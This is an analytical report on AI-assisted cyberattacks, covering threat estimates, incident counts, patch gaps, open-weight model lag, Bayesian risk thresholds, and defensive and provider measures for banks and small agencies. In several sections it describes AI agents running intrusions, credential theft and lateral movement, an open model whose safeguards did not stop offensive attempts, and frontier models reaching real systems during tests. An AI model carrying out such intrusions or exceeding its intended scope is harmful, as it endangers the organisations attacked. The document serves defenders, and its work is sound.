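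### Which terms have changed

AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency, according to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the annual review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In the formula, this mostly increases the number of attempts.

The number of attempts is also the term with the best evidence. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026 a hacker began using AI agents to target more than 1,200 websites. Over the next few weeks, the agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. The hacker paid about $5,000 for AI models, or roughly $4 per site and $50 per breach. A full attempt on a company network costs more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites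 an NCSC figure from March of about £65 per attempt on a simulated company network, though no public model could complete the attack at the time. At either price, money hardly limits the number of attempts.

An agent that lets an actor attack more organisations does not necessarily make that actor attack the same bank more often. A large bank that every serious group was already probing may see only a modest rise in attempts. A small credit union may see a bigger rise because actors who used to ignore it now target it, so it faces more actors rather than more attempts from each.

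Repeated attempts may also add less than the formula implies. According to Martin, the NCSC says that agent frameworks search exhaustively. If an agent has tried everything and failed, a second run a week later will probably fail too, unless a new flaw has appeared or somebody has leaked a password.

The number of capable actors has probably grown, but nobody has a good count. The NCSC points to freely available attack frameworks, cheap open models and illegal resellers, which make attack tools available to more people. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that fairly unsophisticated actors can now rent work that once needed an experienced team, but that AI does not yet give attackers access to organisations with sound basic security. If both claims are right, many more actors could breach a neglected server, but perhaps only a few more could breach a bank with sound security.

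The success rate is the most uncertain term. The hacker with 1,200 targets succeeded about 8 percent of the time. Rates for other documented operators range from 3 to 73 percent, but they aren't comparable. A bank will learn more from hiring testers to attack its own network with current agents than from these rates.

### The autumn counts

Earlier in 2026, Britain's NCSC was handling about four nationally significant incidents a week, much as in October 2025, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026).

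Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in September software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents. Experts had still not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

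These statements can all be true. If hackers who used to type their own commands switch to agents, AI-assisted attacks increase while the total stays the same. Reports also take time to reach officials, so their information in early November may have been out of date. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that security companies also see a rise, although they sell protection against these attacks.

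Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that pace, October's total would be about 1,600, at least eight times the spring rate. The count covers unauthorised access of every kind, with or without AI, though AI may have played a part in many of these breaches.

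According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The warning supports the British and Japanese timing, although it is not a count of campaigns.

Better detection and reporting can inflate such numbers. Suppose 1,000 breaches happen every month and victims notice and report 150 of them. If publicity and better tools raise that to 600, the count quadruples even though the number of breaches hasn't changed. For reporting alone to explain the Japanese figures, victims must have reported at most about one breach in eight in the spring. That is possible, since many breaches go unnoticed, but reporting would have had to improve very quickly over half a year. Attacks probably rose too, but by less than eightfold. A break-in at one supplier can also inflate the count, because dozens of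 its clients may file reports.

AI-assisted attacks are especially prone to this inflation. Martin reports that the NCSC considers current frameworks noisy and easy to detect, so defenders probably catch a larger share of these attacks than of quiet ones. Investigators who have learned to recognise ARTEX may also now call an attack AI-assisted when a year ago they would have blamed an ordinary scanner.

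Some popular indicators are poor measures of attacks. Horne mentioned that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, and Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes the wave of critical disclosures that people called "Black October". Both measure how many flaws people find, and many of those people are defenders. Lambert also considers cryptocurrency thefts a poor sign of new harm, because that industry has always had so many.

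On this evidence, a bank should raise its estimate of attempts, but it should not copy the Japanese ratio into the formula. Tripling the estimate seems a reasonable working assumption for the next few months.

### Time to patch and time to respond

The success rate depends partly on whether attackers exploit a flaw before defenders fix it, and on whether intruders who are already inside finish before somebody stops them.

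AI has made it harder for defenders to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in the public code before the update reaches users, and anyone who studies the change can work out the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Even people who install every update immediately may therefore be exposed for a short time.

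Most organisations are much slower than that. In Verizon's breach data, the median time to fix a flaw known to be under attack was 43 days. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch in hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

Faster patching would offset only part of the ninefold rise in the first example. Verizon found that attackers got in through a software flaw in 31 percent of breaches. If the bank's breaches follow the same pattern, fixing every flaw instantly would cut the attackers' success rate from 2 percent to about 1.4 percent, still far above the 0.22 percent needed to offset the rise. Stolen passwords and deceived employees would account for most of the remaining breaches.

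The relevant figures for the second race are the three hours a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate needed to take over a cloud environment and the six hours Google's attacker needed to steal credentials on a large scale. A bank that needs eight hours to investigate an overnight alarm and shut out the intruder would have been too late both times, although eight hours was usually fast enough when intrusions took weeks.

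An assessment needs separate estimates for patching and for incident response, because a patch prevents a break-in, whereas the response team has to act faster than an intruder who has already broken in. The gap between these six hours and the 43 days therefore doesn't show that attackers are 170 times faster than defenders.

The published intrusions are probably faster than typical ones, because speed is one reason they attracted attention. Defenders also regain some time if noisy tools set off an alarm early. The bank can measure its own time from first alarm to containment in an exercise, preferably one that starts on a Saturday night.

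### When restricted abilities become public

Assessors should also estimate when attackers will have a model that can beat Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network.

The research group Epoch AI compares open-weight and closed models on an index of cyber ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model on the index, GLM-5.3, was at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In July, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

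The estimated gap in general ability is shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months as of May 2026, and Raschka (2026) calculates 93 days for the best open model on 3 December in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Analysts who used these estimates would date the arrival of hacking ability too early.

An open-weight model of similar ability will probably appear in June or July 2027, six to seven months after the Zero Energy announcement of 1 December 2026. The low end of the range the institute gave in July would make it April.

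Two earlier cases suggest that the true lag may be a little under six months. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could build sophisticated exploits by itself. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind without meaningful safeguards. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, and two models with the same kind of ability may not be equally capable. The institute's comparison is better evidence. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer released the weights in November, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as a closed model from June. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

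An open model may be able to complete a harder task before it can do so reliably. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July test in which the earlier Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. One in ten may be enough for an attacker who can easily try again. Ten independent attempts at those odds give a 65 percent chance of at least one success, though they also give defenders more chances to notice the attacker.

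These dates apply only to people who depend on models they can download for free, since a government may have better models of its own and criminals already steal or buy access to commercial ones. The institute notes that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a bank should not expect this part of the threat to shrink.

### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

The three-term formula treats actors, attempts and success as separate, but a new open model could raise all three at once. A Bayesian network can represent the connections between them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using one to decide when an AI model's cyber risk becomes intolerable.

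AI companies mostly set their current thresholds by capability. Amazon's, for example, covers a model that would let someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them. This describes an ability clearly enough but doesn't indicate how many attacks would follow. Jackson and colleagues criticize many thresholds for relying only on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and having little connection to evidence.

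A Bayesian network consists of variables joined by arrows, which run from each variable to those it influences. Every variable has a table with its probability for each combination of the variables that point to it. Multiplying the relevant entries gives the probability of any complete outcome:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. In a very small network for a bank, the result might be a serious breach this year, with two parents: whether a highly capable agent is publicly available and whether the bank's team responds in time. The following probabilities are invented.

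| Capable agent available | Bank responds in time | Chance of a serious breach |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 5% |
| No | No | 30% |
| Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Yes | No | 60% |

Suppose the bank thinks there is a 60 percent chance that such an agent will be available and a 70 percent chance that its team will respond in time. Weighting the four rows by these probabilities gives a 20 percent chance of a serious breach. If a developer then releases such an agent, the chance rises to 25 percent. If instead an exercise shows that the team is too slow, it rises to 48 percent. If the bank's limit is 30 percent, only the exercise result would put it over.

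The calculation can also be run in reverse. After a breach, the probability that the team was too slow rises from 30 to 72 percent, so investigators have reason to check the team's speed first.

Jackson and colleagues would base the probabilities on benchmarks, exercises in which testers attack a system, and other evaluations, combined with information from outside the laboratory. They would update the probabilities as evidence comes in. In their worked example, phishing, they consider how AI affects the realism, targeting and volume of messages and the infrastructure behind them, and what countermeasures can do.

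They acknowledge that Bayesian networks have important limitations. For a bank, the worst is probably the shortage of reliable probabilities to put in them. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs 8 probabilities, and one with ten parents needs 1,024, most of which someone would have to guess. Test results are also hard to convert into real-world probabilities. Zero Energy, for example, has no security team, so a model's success rate there doesn't show how often it would succeed against a defended network.

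A standard network also cannot directly show how attackers and defenders constantly react to each other, because its arrows cannot form a loop. Analysts can get round this by repeating the network for each month, but that requires even more guesses. A small network that shows which unknown matters most is probably more useful to a bank than a large one with a precise-looking result.

### A revised assessment

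The revised assessment should sort actors into at least three tiers: state services and their contractors, organised criminals, and small newcomers who rely on free frameworks. It should estimate the number of actors, the number of attempts and the success rate separately for each tier. Motive, money and patience are better sorting criteria than technical sophistication, which has become a weaker sign of government involvement.

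Money still matters because the same model can do more with a bigger budget. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that measured hacking tasks by how long they would take a person. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of up to 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the units of text a model processes), and up to 10.5 hours with ten million.

Threat assessments should still rank states above the newcomers. Hostile states were behind three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical infrastructure, which includes finance, Horne said in a lecture that Computer Weekly reported. States' share of all attacks on banks may be very different, since most fraud and petty intrusion would never reach the NCSC.

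An annual review is too slow. Lyptus found that the hacking ability of AI models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, it grows more than fourfold between annual reviews but only about 1.4-fold between quarterly ones, though the number of breaches need not grow at the same rate. Updating the main numbers quarterly seems about right, with an extra update if an open-weight model beats a test like Zero Energy, a major supplier suffers a breach, or the bank's team fails an exercise.

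Assessments of low-value targets need to change most. If one actor a year makes a serious attempt on a district council, with a 10 percent chance of success, the council can expect a breach about once in ten years. If ten actors a year now add it to their automated target lists, each with the same chance of success, it can expect about one breach a year, even though its data are no more attractive than before. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes a change in the risk calculus for all organisations, not just prominent ones.

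The same applies to minor systems inside a bank, such as a portal for loan brokers. The NCSC warns that an attacker can now take minutes to find a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, so assuming that nobody would bother to attack a system is no longer a good reason to leave it out of the assessment.

Each estimate should include a probability range. The NCSC uses a fixed scale on which "realistic possibility" means roughly 40 to 50 percent and "highly likely" means 80 to 90 percent. A bank could adopt the same scale and state separately how good the evidence is. It might write that attempts are highly likely to rise over the next six months, with moderate confidence because the public counts may reflect better reporting rather than more attempts.

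For the example bank, 10 to 30 actors, 4 to 12 attempts each and a success rate of 0.2 to 2 percent give from 0.08 to 7.2 breaches a year. The extremes are unlikely, because all three terms would have to be at the same end of their ranges. Better information about the success rate would help most, because it contributes a factor of ten to the spread, while actors and attempts contribute a factor of three each.

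The assessment should also name in advance the signs that would prove it wrong. If serious attempts recorded in the bank's logs, counted the same way throughout, don't rise over two quarters, the estimate of attempts is too high. If attempts rise but breaches at similar banks don't, the success rate must be falling. If no open-weight model has matched the Zero Energy result by the end of 2027, the lag is longer than Epoch AI's estimate implies.

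Other signs would show that the assessment is too optimistic, including agents that work quietly enough to avoid alarms, a true beginner getting deep into a well-defended bank, and a clear rise in Britain's total of four major incidents a week, not just in the AI-assisted share.

The bank can test the breach estimate within a year. If it faces 2.88 expected breaches, it has about a 5 percent chance of having none that year, compared with 45 percent at the old figure of 0.8. A year without a breach would be strong evidence for the lower figure, provided the bank would have noticed one. Spies who copy mail and leave everything running may go undetected for more than a year, so the test works better for thieves than for intelligence services.

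## What defenders and model providers can do

A bank can't control how many people attack it, but it can lower their chance of success and limit what they reach. Martin quotes Britain's NCSC as saying in November 2026 that best practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen in attacks with AI agents.

That leaves out attacks the NCSC has not seen, and the quietest ones are the most likely to be missing. Bulgaria's government announced that hackers had kept covert access to state networks for five years, according to *CTO at NCSC Summary*, a newsletter by the agency's chief technology officer (Whitehouse, 2026).

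The NCSC has changed its deadlines more than its advice this year. In a March post on frontier AI, summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski, it reported that the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it in eighteen months. They still did badly at reverse engineering and at managing several processes at once. In April the government told businesses to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against ordinary ones, according to WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*. By 1 December, after two models had beaten Zero Energy, the NCSC wanted updates installed within hours. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC also considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date.

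### Closing known flaws faster

In May, Whitehouse told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI uncovers flaws that have gone unnoticed for years. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* describes the recommended policy as "update by default". Under this policy, organisations turn on automatic updates wherever they can and rank the rest by risk. They fix critical flaws at once if attackers are already exploiting them, especially on internet-facing systems. Safety-critical systems are an exception.

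Automatic updates avoid the days or weeks of waiting for somebody's approval, but a faulty update also spreads quickly. In July 2024, one from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. A bank can reduce this risk by updating a small share of its machines first and watching them for an hour or two, which still meets the NCSC's target.

Even patching within hours is too slow for some systems. Attackers exploited one vulnerable cloud system within 120 seconds of its deployment, according to Darktrace's *Securing AI*, so new systems need their updates before they go online. Other systems can't be updated because their makers no longer support them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*, Whitehouse advises replacing these systems or paying to bring them back into support, which accounts for much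 of the expense.

### Exposing less to the internet

The NCSC's first priority in December was for organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there. Many others can go behind a company login or a private network connection. According to KBY Technologies, if an old system must stay online but nobody can scan, update or monitor it, the organisation should assume that somebody has already broken into it.

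Exposing fewer services to the internet protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, which patching can't do. It also helps against the attacks the NCSC describes, in which agents quickly tried one internet-facing service after another. Suppose a bank has 40 small services online, and each has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that an agent could exploit this year. If the flaws are independent and agents try every service, the bank has a 33 percent chance of at least one break-in. With 10 services online, the chance falls to just under 10 percent.

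Moving services onto a private network can inconvenience customers, brokers and suppliers, who may need another login or lose a service they liked. Some services have to stay public, such as the application that Afghan citizens used for complaints. The equipment that protects a private network is exposed to the internet, so it needs updates sooner than almost anything behind it.

### Stronger sign-in and weaker credentials

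The NCSC recommends passkeys, and a second login factor where passkeys aren't possible. A passkey is a secret key, stored on a phone or computer, that works only with the genuine website, so a thief can't use a fake login page to collect anything reusable. A six-digit code gives less protection because a thief can trick people into typing it into the fake page.

Passkeys would probably not have stopped GTG-20006, because its victims approved its access on Microsoft's real sign-in page. Administrators can block that kind of approval for staff who never need it. Passkeys also don't protect the keys that programs use to log in to each other, which developers often leave in files.

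An organisation should therefore plan for some credentials to be stolen and limit what each one can access. In an agent-driven attack called JADEPUFFER, the agent searched for database credentials and used them to move towards its target. Outpost24's *Agentic AI Security Risks* concludes that defenders should treat credentials as part of the attack path, because an agent can test very quickly where each one works. A web server's key, for example, should give read access only to the few tables that the website displays. Keys should also expire soon, but an attacker who can renew them, as GTG-20006 did with scheduled jobs, keeps access until somebody cancels it.

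Cutting permissions is slow, and a mistake can stop a payroll program or lock out an administrator. No public comparison shows how much cutting permissions reduces successful attacks by agents. The best argument for it is that most of these attacks depend at some point on lateral movement, which depends heavily on credentials that grant more access than necessary.

### Watching behaviour

Defenders can watch for suspicious behaviour, because an intruder whose agent rebuilds a detected tool still has to use it. A clerk's account that opens forty mailboxes at 3 a.m. is suspicious whatever program it uses. Current agents are also easy to notice, though the NCSC warns that this could change if the makers of attack frameworks start to prioritise stealth.

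Decoys are more useful against agents because agents search exhaustively. A bank can leave a fake password in a file that no employee has any reason to open, and set an alarm to go off if anyone tries it. An agent that tests every credential it finds is likely to set off the alarm, and false alarms will be very rare.

Only part of what attackers do happens on the network. Cardiet, Abzug and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Anthropic's Attacker-AI Data Means for Detection* that attackers still use AI mostly on their own machines, where a victim can't see it. Their employer, Vectra AI, sells network detection, which makes the admission somewhat more credible.

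### Rehearsing an attack that takes hours

The NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* advises organisations to have a tested response plan. Since an intrusion may be over within a night, the most useful thing to test is probably who can disconnect a system without first contacting the chief executive.

Software could disconnect a compromised device faster than a person could. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has a framework for deciding when such automated actions are safe, based on their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, Martin reports. Cutting one laptop off the network affects one person, and a technician can undo it in minutes, so a bank could let software do it. Cutting off the payment system would affect every customer and might leave payments half finished. A person should make that decision,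 but the bank can settle in advance who decides, on what evidence and within how many minutes.

Rehearsals take skilled staff away from other work, and at a small organisation the same two people may have to both run the exercise and take part in it. Even a well-rehearsed response cannot retrieve data that has already left the network.

### What threat-intelligence teams should record

Analysts could make cases much easier to compare by answering the same few questions about the agent each time. The table gives the answers for the June 2026 attacks on Thai and Afghan government systems, which Hunt.io reported in July.

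| Question | Thai and Afghan attacks |
|---|---|
| Who chose the targets? | Not known, though an automated score ranked the hosts |
| Who chose each step? | The model in the saved sessions, apparently a person in some other work |
| Who approved risky steps? | Not known |
| Which scaffold and which model? | Claude Code, running DeepSeek-v4-pro |
| What is the evidence? | Session files from 8 to 12 June, on an exposed server |

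Recording what is unknown matters as much as recording the answers, because a label such as "AI-orchestrated" hides the gaps and readers tend to assume the most dramatic answer. Listing the scaffold and model separately also shows which company could have seen the requests. This takes perhaps an hour per case, but a team with only a victim's logs will often have to write "not known" four times.

Besides indicators of compromise, teams should share evidence of orchestration, such as the order in which an agent tries things, how fast it retries after a failure and what notes it leaves for later sessions. These patterns tend to last longer than file fingerprints, which go out of date as soon as an agent rebuilds the file, because an operator who has spent weeks on a scaffold is less likely to replace it. If the scaffold is public, as with ARTEX, the patterns identify only the tool, not who is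 using it.

Session logs can contain victims' passwords and stolen records, so somebody has to remove these before sharing the logs. Publishing the logs also helps attackers see what to change. Banks can avoid some of these problems by sharing within FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing group, but small public bodies outside such groups then wouldn't see the logs.

Finally, teams should rank groups mainly by what they have achieved, whom they pursue and how long they keep trying, rather than by technical sophistication alone. A ranking based only on sophistication would put the hacker who spent about $5,000 on AI models and got into about 100 companies well below a group that wrote its own elegant malware and breached one embassy, even though the hacker is the greater threat to most companies. Sophistication should still count, because a careful group is harder to detect and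 its known victims are probably a smaller share of all its victims.

### What model providers can stop

#### Bans and classifiers

Banning an account ends one operator's use of one company's model, often in the middle of an operation. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts over about ten days. The 832 accounts in Anthropic's study are a subset of those it banned for malicious cyber activity that year. But a ban usually comes after some harm, and the operator may be able to use another model. When OpenAI disabled an account that it linked to the solo operator in Zhuhai, the operator still had a DeepSeek model.

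Misuse classifiers can act earlier. These programs score requests and answers for signs of misuse, so that the company can block them or send them to an investigator. The main difficulty is that attackers are rare and their requests often resemble ordinary security work. Suppose 100 sessions in a million are malicious, and a classifier catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It flags 90 attackers and 9,999 innocent users, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged sessions is malicious. Blocking every flagged session would obstruct many defenders, while investigating every one would require a large staff and let attackers keep working until their sessions were reviewed. Providers publish too little about their error rates for outsiders to know how realistic this example is.

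#### Verified access and restricted release

Verified access deals with the same problem by checking the user. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives approved security professionals more permissive models, so the public version can refuse more. But some attackers would pass the check. Integrity Technology Group, which worked for China's Ministry of State Security, is a real cybersecurity company, and one of the students in GTG-10007 had interned at another. Providers can keep monitoring approved users, which should catch some of these attackers.

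Providers can go further by restricting who gets a model. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's report that the model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser by itself. The restriction seems to have kept outsiders from getting access, since the criminals known to have sought a pre-release Claude model failed to get it and Anthropic found no use of Mythos for malicious hacking.

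The restriction gave defenders about 150 days before GLM-5.3 offered strong abilities of the same kind to anyone. The median repair time in Verizon's data is 43 days, so a developer had to find a flaw and release the fix within about 107 days for half of all organisations to install it in time. Organisations probably take longer to repair flaws that nobody is exploiting yet. Glasswing and Trusted Access are better described as a useful head start than as a "structural inflection point", the term used in LRQA's *The Defenders Window*.

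Restricting access can also hurt defenders. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for any foreign person to use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and that international access to the more widely used model returned only on 1 July. Defenders who relied on these models went without them for almost three weeks, while attackers using downloaded models were unaffected.

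#### Published reports

Threat reports help people who never use the provider's model. Without Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, MITRE would have had no entry for the group, and banks would not know that the hackers were interested in them. Anthropic wrote at the time that it planned to publish such reports regularly. But the company chooses which cases to publish, so reports are more useful when they include indicators and session evidence, which outsiders can check.

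#### Open-weight models

All of these measures work only if requests pass through the provider's computers. Once an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer has no account to ban and no session to score. Training a model to refuse harmful requests has offered only limited protection so far. When the British and American AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations.

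The largest open models are still hard to run privately. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would require about 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A government can easily afford that, while a lone hacker is more likely to rent the model from a hosting company. Hosting companies could ban abusers and run classifiers too, though attackers can choose from many hosts in many countries. Smaller models will improve, so this obstacle probably won't last.

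### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Chismon makes the best case that AI agents favour attackers. Agents do well on tasks whose results they can check, and an attacking agent can tell whether a break-in worked. A defending agent often can't tell whether it succeeded, because a night without alerts may mean that the defences held or that nobody noticed the intruder. Defenders can also tolerate far fewer mistakes. An attacker can fail many times, but a bank could not accept a defensive agent that wrongly disconnected even one branch a week. Somebody therefore has to check each important action and answer for it, which slows defenders down to human speed.

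In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. This is further evidence that offensive agents can break into some systems on the real internet, even when nobody intends them to.

Defenders' greatest advantage is that they can search their own systems before attackers do, with access to the source code, and a single fix can protect everyone who installs it. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which teams used frontier models to scan public code from across government. In *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, Witts (2026) reports that Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said in June that AI was finding flaws in government systems that would once have taken "weeks or months"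 to find. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers knew of the flaw, and developers fixed it before anyone exploited it.

Attackers should eventually run short of flaws to exploit if defenders keep finding old ones faster than programmers create new ones, but defenders may not keep up that pace. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that people with little coding expertise now use AI to produce software that ends up in companies' systems, and some of it will be insecure. The UK government team also cautions that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily lead to finding and fixing real flaws.

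The evidence on AI in day-to-day defence is weaker. Companies that monitor networks for clients say AI has cut investigations from hours to minutes, but they are selling the service. IBM's 2024 study found that organisations that used security AI and automation extensively saved over two million dollars per breach on average. Those organisations may also have had better staff and bigger budgets, which could explain part of the difference.

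Much of the dispute over whether AI favours attackers or defenders is about timing. The NCSC expects attackers to benefit more at first, but believes AI can improve security overall if defenders adopt it at least as quickly. On present evidence, AI helps defenders most with finding flaws and attackers most with exploiting those that remain unfixed. Which side gains more depends largely on how quickly ordinary organisations install the fixes, and the 43-day median favours attackers.

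### A large bank and a small public agency

Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the researcher Rebecca Slayton, who argues that the balance between attack and defence depends on what it costs each organisation to build and manage its capabilities. The balance may therefore differ between a bank and a district council.

A large bank can employ people to check what an AI tool finds, hire testers to attack its systems with current agents, and apply for verified access. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) expects the largest organisations to be less vulnerable than most for similar reasons. But a bank has thousands of systems, some of them decades old, and a wrong automatic action could stop payments. It makes sense for a bank to start by using AI to search its code and sort its alerts, and to automate only narrow actions it can quickly undo.

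A small agency faces the same attackers but may have only one IT manager. An AI tool that lists 300 flaws is little use to someone who has time to fix ten. But the agency has fewer systems, so it can switch on automatic updates everywhere, close services that few people use, and move its email and website to a supplier that maintains them. It then depends on the supplier's security, which is usually better than its own. The NCSC's free Early Warning service alerts organisations to possible attacks on their networks.

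The NCSC also plans a system called Cyber Shield that would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Small agencies could gain more from it than banks, because they have so few staff to do this work. But Chismon says that agentic defence is not ready to be relied on, and for now a council will get more protection from retiring an old server than from buying an agent to monitor it.
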